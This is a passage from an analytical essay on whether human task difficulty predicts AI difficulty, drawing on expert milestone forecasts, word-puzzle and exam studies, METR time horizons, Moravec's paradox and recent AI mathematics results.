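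Several milestones share a date, and each of those gets the average of the places they fill. Four arrived in 2022, for example, and fill the fourth to seventh places, so each has a rank of 5.5. The unreached milestone comes last. The shortcut formula for ρ that uses squared differences is exact only without ties, so this calculation uses the full version. With x for the expected rank, y for the actual rank, and 5.5 as the average of the ranks from 1 to 10,

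ρ = Σ(x − 5.5)(y − 5.5) / √(Σ(x − 5.5)² × Σ(y − 5.5)²)

| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Reached | x | y | (x − 5.5)(y − 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2019 | 1 | 1 | 20.25 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2021 | 2 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
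| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | not yet | 5 | 10 | −2.25 |
| Write a history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 6 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | 8 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2022 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2026 | 10 | 9 | 15.75 |

The last column adds up to 38. The squared distances from 5.5 add up to 80 for the expected ranks and 77 for the actual ones. So ρ = 38 / √(80 × 77) = 38 / 78.5, or about 0.48.

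The experts' forecasts correlated moderately with machine difficulty (ρ = 0.48). This correlation doesn't measure how well human difficulty predicts AI's progress, because the forecasts only partly followed the human order.

The correlation is also only an illustration, because the ten milestones are hand-picked. Eight were chosen because AI had reached them by 2023, and a random ordering of ten would give a correlation at least as high just under one time in ten. Dropping a single milestone can change ρ a good deal. It would be 0.63 without laundry and 0.37 without the theorems. One proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, also falls short of proving self-chosen theorems "routinely and autonomously". Counting the theorems as unreached for that reason, tied with laundry, would make ρ 0.52.

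Angry Birds, the bestseller and the Putnam are missing because Alexander's grading, which listed all three as unreached, is three years old. AI models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably match the best student competitors on the Putnam, but this is an inference and doesn't provide a date. The three can still be included without exact dates. If each was reached after the history essay or hasn't been reached yet, ρ for the thirteen milestones is between about 0.3 and 0.5, whatever order the three came in.

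### Wrong order or wrong pace?

The same table looks very different when the forecast errors are measured in years. The experts were within a year on poker, images, sorting, simple factual questions and the history essay. Three tasks they expected in 2026 came four or five years early. The theorems came forty years early, and laundry is already about five years late.

The theorems came ninth of the ten milestones, and the experts had ranked them last. That is one of the smallest errors in rank, but the forty-year error in timing is by far the largest. Most of the timing error is therefore an error about the pace of progress. If the experts had been right about the order but progress had sped up a few years after they answered, the tasks they expected soonest would have come roughly on time and the distant ones much too early. Nine of the ten milestones fit that pattern fairly well, although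 Python programs came before several tasks that the experts had expected sooner.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had thought were hype, also underestimated progress.

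Underestimating the pace of AI progress could also explain the late forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't explain the laundry forecasts. If that had been the experts' only error, robots should have been folding clothes well before 2022. The experts expected laundry about 44 years before the theorems, as human difficulty would suggest, but the theorems came first.

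## How closely do human and machine difficulty agree when both are measured?

When researchers measure human and machine difficulty on the same items, the two usually agree, but only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations (ρ) mostly between 0.1 and 0.5. The time a task takes people is a useful guide to whether an AI will manage it within software work, but it can be badly misleading when comparing tasks from different fields. In 2025, the best AI systems completed about half of the programming tasks that take people an hour or two, but struggled with computer chores that take people a few minutes.

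### Word puzzles and exam questions

Some of the most precise data on human difficulty come from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players get seven letters and look for words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include one compulsory letter. A word's human difficulty is the share of players who miss it. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 daily puzzles with 2,710 answers and results from 10,000 players per puzzle. They gave the same puzzles to seven language models in 39 configurations, which differed in whether the model reasoned before answering and how much it could write.

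All seven models tended to miss the words that people missed. ρ ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, and was highest for the two strongest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. If both sets of scores have a roughly bell-shaped spread, ρ can be converted into P, the chance that the human order is right for a random pair of items:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A ρ of 0.28 gives 59%, and a ρ of 0.42 gives 64%.

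Some disagreements were extreme. On average, 91% of players found the word "data", but the models missed it in 94% of their attempts. Most of the 39 configurations used Qwen models, which did much worse overall, but their poor results don't explain the whole gap. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the configurations made 195 attempts and found it about twelve times. Even if all twelve successes came from the nine Claude and GPT-5-mini configurations, those nine still missed the word in about 33 of 45 attempts. Results for "papa" and "illicit" were similar. Hints on the game's website may have raised the human success rates a little, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

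Exams give a similar range of correlations. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on more than 4,000 questions from four exams, with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. Each model rated the difficulty of the questions after being shown the correct answers, and the study separately recorded which questions the models got wrong.

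| Exam | ρ between students' difficulty and models' ratings (average) | ρ between students' difficulty and models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' errors match students' difficulties even less well than the models' difficulty ratings do. This is true when the comparison is with the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings had an average ρ of 0.44. Across all the models, however, errors and ratings have the same average ρ, 0.28.

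Although the averages match, a model's difficulty ratings predict its own mistakes poorly, so asking a model what is difficult is a poor substitute for testing it. The typical model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had answered correctly only 56% of the time. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

The figure for the medical exam is low partly because the exam was too easy for the models. At least 90% of them solved about three quarters of the questions, including 70% of those in the hardest third for students. That left few failures for human difficulty to predict. Questions that were easy for students but hard for the models were rare. On every exam, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for students went unsolved by more than half of the models.

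In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made more errors on items that people found harder, but that no range of easy items was free of errors, so users couldn't pick a level of human difficulty below which the models were reliable. Those models are now several generations old, and some newer ones make no mistakes on some easy tests.

All of these studies measured how people performed. Judging difficulty by features of the text works much less well. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) examined 3,647 items from a dataset in which people had labelled how two sentences relate. Sentence length, rare words and complicated grammar had almost no correlation with which items were hard for three small, older models to learn, though disagreement among the human labellers did correlate with it.

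### Comparing whole tasks

Forecasters usually need to compare different tasks, such as writing code and driving a car, rather than two questions from the same exam. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) made both kinds of comparison, between tasks and between questions within a task. It tested 22 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had attempted in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, other people's beliefs and feelings, completing visual patterns, and mentally rotating shapes.

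Across the six tasks, children and models tended to find the same ones hard, and the larger models matched the children better. But two random groups of the children matched each other more closely than even the best models matched the children. The models did well on vocabulary, but all of them scored close to chance on mental rotation.

Within each task, the correlations were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, for example, children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, whereas the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item in the analysis correctly, so they had no errors to compare with the children's. Zhou and colleagues found no such error-free range in older models, though this one comes from a test for children.

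The result across tasks rests on only six data points. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had more tasks but fewer people. It tests text embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. The researchers also gave nine general language models, including GPT-5, the same instructions as their human annotators. The 19 tasks, in several languages, fell into three groups: labelling texts by sentiment or toxicity, ranking documents by relevance, and judging how similar two sentences are.

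People and language models tended to do well on the same tasks, with a ρ of 0.52. By the formula above, the human order of difficulty would match the models' order for about 68% of task pairs. Among individual models, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. With only 19 tasks, the true overall ρ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Only one or two people did each task, on 20 to 50 examples.

Some of the agreement may also come from flaws in the tests. On a task of labelling the emotion in short texts, the two annotators chose the same label only 52% of the time. Their answers matched the official label 46% of the time, and GPT-5's matched it 38% of the time. If a label is close to arbitrary, both people and models will often get it "wrong", which makes what they find difficult look more alike than it is.

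HUME's scores can also be used to test whether human difficulty is a better guide within one kind of task than between kinds. For GPT-5, ρ over all 19 tasks is 0.47. Calculating ρ for each kind from the published scores gives 0.50 for the seven labelling tasks, 0.31 for the six ranking tasks and 0.43 for the six similarity tasks. These groups are tiny, but there is no sign that human scores predict better within a kind. In LEVANTE-bench, agreement was stronger between tasks than within them.

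However, these tasks are similar to one another. All are short exercises that a person can do at a screen, and most have a fixed set of answers. The milestones in AI forecasts are much more varied. Comparing them requires a measure of human difficulty that applies to all of them, and the obvious candidate is working time.

### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time to measure AI's progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes. AI usually finishes them several times faster than people do.

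To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and p is the AI's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α represents the AI's ability, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the human time doubles. At the time horizon, h, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so α = β log₂ h. Substituting this gives

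p = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the slope β averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's original set of tasks. At that slope, each doubling of the time a task takes humans divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

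| Human time | Compared with the horizon | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | one eighth | 86% |
| 34 minutes | one quarter | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | half | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | equal | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | double | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | four times | 23% |

The 50% in the table is an average over many tasks, and tasks that take people about the same time can differ widely in difficulty for the same AI. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

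Time may predict success partly because longer tasks contain more steps. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 69-step task only 50% of the time (0.99⁶⁹). The philosopher Toby Ord explores this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord also notes exceptions, since AI fails at some simple spatial tasks and quickly finishes other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

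### How well time fits software tasks

Human time fits the software results well over a wide range, but poorly over part of it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and machine difficulty from the data, rather than assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

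Overall, tasks that took people longer were clearly harder for AI, but difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster could reasonably have expected AI to succeed at a five-minute task before a five-hour one, but had little reason to expect it to succeed at a five-minute task before a 20-minute one.

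The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much problems with the human times affect METR's time horizons. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would lengthen them by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

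In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that language models trained to reason wrote longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer, both within one type of problem and between types. This shows that people and models put more effort into similar problems, but not that they fail on the same ones, since a model may write a great deal and still get the answer right.

### From two hours to a working week

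Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

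METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with a new task set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

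For the update, METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, where a program can't check the answer. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring an argument presumably takes much less than a week, so a week-long horizon on software doesn't mean AI can do everything a person can do in a week.

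### The same hour in different fields

METR's 2025 comparison across domains shows how much the type of work can matter. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and data on Tesla's self-driving software. On programming, science questions and competition mathematics, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On tasks that required using a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

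The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* describes OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. People completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of around 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Clumsy tools may have been part of the problem, since METR notes that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

A gap this large can reverse the human order of difficulty. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 100 minutes for programming and two minutes for using a computer screen, which is 50 times shorter, and that β is 0.6 for both. Its chance of completing a one-hour programming task is 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × log₂ 0.6)), or 61%. Its chance of completing a ten-minute screen task is 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × log₂ 5)), or 20%. The AI is three times as likely to complete the programming task, even though that task takes a person six times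 as long.

A forecaster who applied the programming horizon to all computer work would have been about two years too early, which is a moderate error. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at one doubling every four months. METR also estimated that screen tasks were about two years behind programming tasks, and found that both horizons were growing at similar rates.

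Driving differed in that its rate of progress was also lower. METR used a separate method for Tesla's driving software and estimated about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with about three for software tasks. At those rates, the gap between driving and software tasks would grow about fivefold every year.

In some fields, task length had little effect on how well models did. Models answered questions about hour-long videos only slightly less well than questions about short ones. On graduate-level science questions, the time humans took predicted the results of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, fairly well, but only weakly predicted those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The price of a freelance programming job, a plausible measure of its difficulty, wasn't significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

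The claim that human difficulty is a useful guide to AI difficulty within a field but not between fields is therefore partly right. It fits METR's results for programming, screen use and driving, but not those from HUME or LEVANTE-bench, where human scores gave some guidance between similar tasks. METR's fields are much further apart than those tasks, and most lists of AI milestones mix tasks at least as different as METR's.

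METR's domain estimates are rough, because for many benchmarks it had only overall scores and estimated human times. They also date from mid-2025, and the horizons have grown since. But METR covered few domains in which AI did badly, and none of its benchmarks tested most of the key skills of managers or nurses. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, which would make the gaps between fields larger than those it measured.

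## Is the opposite rule, that machines find hard things easy, any better?

The opposite rule is worse than the human order when applied to every task, because most measured correlations between human and machine difficulty are positive. In the Spelling Bee study, for example, the reversed order would be right for only 36% to 41% of word pairs. But the rule comes from Moravec's paradox, which began as a narrower claim about reasoning, perception and movement, and that claim has held up much better.

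### What Moravec observed

Hans Moravec built mobile robots at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University. His *Robots That Rove* (1984) describes researchers' first attempts to connect computers to cameras and mechanical arms, in about 1965. The robots had to pick up bright cubes from a dark table. Their computers were more powerful than the ones that had "aced" chess, geometry and calculus problems, but the robots managed to grab a block only sometimes, with luck. A later robot, the Stanford Cart, stopped to compute for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move and took about five hours to cross a large room.

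In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec concluded that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, gives his rough estimate that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

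Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert spent several years at MIT on a robot that built towers from children's blocks. Minsky recalled in *Easy Things Are Hard*, part of *The Society of Mind* (1986), that the robot needed hundreds of small programs for seeing, grasping and moving. Even keeping it from reusing a block already in the tower was a problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that early AI researchers had treated intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus.

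In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker described the main lesson of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His version covers every problem, whereas Moravec had compared particular kinds.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec's explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. They don't notice how well they see because everyone else sees just as well. To match people, a machine therefore has to meet a very high standard in perception and a low one in reasoning.

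Longhand arithmetic shows how low the human standard can be. Moravec (2000) pointed out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. If the same brain were rewired as ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second and be a million times faster than early computers.

Minsky explained the difficulty of common sense by the variety of knowledge it requires, rather than by evolution. In *Uncommon Sense*, another part of *The Society of Mind*, he noted that a 1961 program could solve college calculus problems with about a hundred facts, most of them alike. A child building a house of blocks has to know about shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance, and each kind of knowledge has to be stored and used in its own way. On this account, common sense should become easier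 for a machine that can absorb many kinds of knowledge at once. Language models have absorbed many kinds of written knowledge, which may be why they gained a good deal of common sense before robots gained much dexterity.

The strongest modern version of the evolutionary argument is Erdil's (2024) essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Erdil argues that for a skill to be hard for machines, it must be old and must also have been valuable enough for natural selection to keep improving it. Communication is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Being a good communicator is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, whereas better eyesight helps regardless.

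Erdil then asks what evolution could have improved. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information. Storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution can't have written adult skills into the genome, so it must have improved the brain's layout and learning methods.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over a billion seconds (about 30 years) of learning. The leading AI systems of 2024 had used at least as much computation and far more data. Erdil concludes that where people still did better, the brain must have better algorithms, and that these are most likely to be found in evolutionarily old skills that were under strong natural selection.

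This also suggests why such skills look easy. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, and strong selection leaves little variation. Erdil turns this into a forecasting rule: the wider the gap between typical and top performers with equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task. One commenter on Erdil's essay objected that Olympic gymnasts control their bodies far better than ordinary people. Another replied that walking and running are the better test. A walker can finish a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runner takes, but 4.5 times as much thinking time wouldn't help a random person beat a chess champion. The comparison is loose because running time and thinking time are different kinds of quantity. The rule lacks the common measure of variation it needs.

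In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing and parts of senior management relatively early. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because it demands dexterity. Two years later, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and can finish week-long software tasks, while robots still can't reliably do the laundry.

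That is a good start, but it is weak evidence for the evolutionary argument in particular. AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and programming in 2024, so extending the trend would have produced the same forecast. A later essay, Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extending trends is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. It defends arguments like the evolutionary one mainly for tasks AI can't do at all.

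Evolution can also only explain why people are good or bad at a task. By Erdil's criteria, AI should learn to predict stock prices early, because the skill is new in evolutionary terms, people's results vary enormously and there is plenty of data. But it remains hard for both people and machines, largely because prices respond to news that hasn't happened yet.

### How selected examples can reverse a correlation

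The AI pioneer Allen Newell called the idea a "myth" five years before *Mind Children*. In a history of the field's disputes, Newell (1983) traced it to a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. Those who wrote programs to manipulate symbols worked on games, puzzles and theorems, while those who used continuous quantities, as in early neural networks, worked on recognising letters, speech and images. Each group had chosen the tasks that best suited its methods, so the early record of successes partly reflected which tasks each group had tried.

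In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a broader case against the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He argues that researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, like measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and tend to neglect tasks that are hard for both, like picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, instead attributes the paradox to memory, because people remember the cases that surprised them.

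A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Sort 100 imaginary tasks into four groups of 25, according to whether each is easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Let A be the number of tasks in each of the two groups where people and AI agree, and D the number in each of the two where they disagree. If easy counts as 0 and hard as 1, the correlation is

ρ = (A² − D²) / (A + D)² = (A − D) / (A + D)

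With 25 tasks in every group, ρ is 0. Now suppose people mention only 5 of the 25 tasks in each agreeing group because they find the rest too dull. Then ρ = (5 − 25) / (5 + 25), or about −0.67. Hard and easy now look largely reversed, though the tasks haven't changed.

The same selection can hide a positive correlation.

| A | D | ρ for all 100 tasks | A after selection | ρ after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
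| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | −0.67 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.2 | 6 | −0.54 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.4 | 7 | −0.36 |

The last two rows start with correlations in the range that researchers have mostly measured. If people forget four fifths of the agreeing tasks, the remaining examples show a positive correlation only when the true correlation is above 0.67.

This proves only that selection could have produced the popular rule. Nobody has counted the tasks in each group, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Someone could raise the correlation just by adding trivial tasks to the "easy for both" group.

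Forecasters can narrow the problem by leaving out everything AI already does, but the reverse rule fails on the remaining tasks. It implies that AI will decipher lost scripts and build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, before it can fold a shirt.

The computers of Moravec's time really were much better at calculus than at picking up blocks, so selection doesn't explain away his original observation. A comment on the forum post suggests how this can coexist with a positive correlation. Suppose each kind of problem has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 10, on which each step means ten times as much computation. People might find a visual recognition problem easy at 8 and difficult at 9. They might find a problem with symbols easy at 0.5 (about three items) and very difficult at 1.5 (about thirty).

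A computer that can handle anything up to 5 on either scale would solve all the symbol problems and none of the recognition problems. Within each kind, the order of difficulty is the same for people and the computer, but a symbol problem that most people can't solve is easier for the computer than a recognition problem that any child can solve. The numbers are invented, but METR found a similar gap between programming and using a computer screen.

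### How Narayanan's claims have held up

Narayanan's claim that nobody had ever tested the paradox is too strong for the popular version, since several of the studies that measured human and machine difficulty on the same items came out before 2026. Their results support Narayanan's conclusion. The claim that nobody had tested it is more accurate for Moravec's own version, because those studies used on-screen tasks and hardly tested movement.

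The claim about computer vision is largely right. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically in about 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, but researchers had only recently begun running them on graphics processors. An ability that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve became much easier for machines within a few years. Narayanan warns that the same could happen in robotics, so the paradox doesn't mean that manual jobs are safe. Other parts of vision, such as counting objects in a picture, took longer.

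Narayanan's view of reasoning has held up less well. The essay called superhuman AI reasoning a myth and said that reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Ten months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that superhuman reasoning is real, at least in mathematics.

However, Narayanan also suggested that AI's reasoning might be limited by a lack of ways to check it. Programs can check proofs but can't give quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. AI's poor results on METR's tests of judgement fit this suggestion. The November proof therefore refutes the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that AI can replace lawyers.

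It also bears on Narayanan's doubts about the evolutionary explanation. Moravec believed that human reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. Narayanan speculated that, if so, a machine might not be able to learn abstract reasoning separately from seeing and moving. Language models, which have no bodies, have now learned to prove major theorems. But they learned from text by people who have bodies, so they may have picked up some of that older knowledge indirectly.

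### Moravec's own forecasts

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the paradox to predict the order in which computers would match human abilities. He compared computers' progress to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover everything within about fifty years.

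Much of that order has proved correct, since AI became good at proving theorems before it became good at doing laundry. Social interaction fits less well. Chatbots could converse fluently long before robots could tidy a kitchen, although text conversation is only part of social life.

Moravec's dates were much less accurate. *The Universal Robot* forecast robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and robots that could reason much like people only between 2030 and 2040. Moravec thought a reasoning program would need a robot's tidy internal model of its surroundings before it could deal with the real world. He therefore put chores decades before general reasoning, as someone ranking tasks by human difficulty would have done.

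In 2000, Moravec still thought that a robot capable of "almost any simple chore" might arrive by 2010, using a computer that ran five billion instructions a second. He thought matching the whole human brain would take about 100 trillion. Erdil estimated that a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip already in use in 2024, was in that range, or about 20,000 times as powerful as Moravec had thought sufficient for chores. Computing power therefore can't have been the only obstacle to building such a robot.

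The paradox is still a useful warning against assuming that AI will soon be able to do a task because people do it without effort. But it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do a task, or to rank two tasks of the same kind, such as folding laundry and wiring a house.

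## Why did mathematics fall so much earlier than expected?

Mathematics fell early because AI can practise it entirely on a computer, where a program can check each attempt, and because AI companies chose to spend heavily on it. Neither reason depends on how hard people find a theorem. Some forecasters foresaw part of this but still gave low odds to what happened in 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

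The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. It sets six problems, and fully solving four or five usually earns a gold medal. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the 2008 olympiad, discussed whether an AI could win gold by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

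Both men thought gold was unlikely, so a single result couldn't settle the argument. But gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so after a gold, a reader who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Four olympiads without a gold would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84).

Christiano noticed difficulty projection and partly corrected for it in his forecast. His more confident prediction was that the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines, and he gave AI a 4% chance of solving one. Among people, solving the hardest problem is closely correlated with winning gold. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano decided that the correlation was much weaker for machines, because some years have several problems that a computer can work through mechanically. He therefore gave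 AI a higher chance of winning gold than of solving the hardest problem. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed to the 2015 olympiad, where specialised programs might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

Other forecasters were no more optimistic. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate took part in a forecasting tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their low estimates for mathematics.

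In 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard by solving four of the six IMO problems. It mainly used AlphaProof, which Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* describes as a specialised system that writes formal proofs. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold, scoring 35 out of 42 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It solved five problems and missed the sixth, which the human contestants also found hardest. Christiano had been right that the hardest problem would give machines trouble, but Deep Think reached gold without solving it.

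### From contests to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions and take a good contestant an hour or two. Research problems can take years, and nobody knows in advance which methods will work. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on problems from their own research. In the June 2026 round, a system built in Zurich and Aarhus solved six or seven of the ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the model at its core, solved four or five on its own. The scores are uncertain because graders accepted proofs with minor, fixable flaws, and some answers were borderline. Howlett (2026) also reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the systems produced a lot of rubbish, which people had to sift through.

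Much more famous results followed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main ones. In May, OpenAI settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

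Collections like this show what AI can do but are a poor guide to how often it succeeds, because a company can leave out its failures. First Proof avoids that problem because mathematicians chose its ten questions beforehand, and the Riemann hypothesis avoids it too. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that people could reasonably have wondered whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades.

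The Riemann hypothesis says that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only on a particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August, Anthropic published a partial result by its language model, Claude. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Howlett wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to a full proof.

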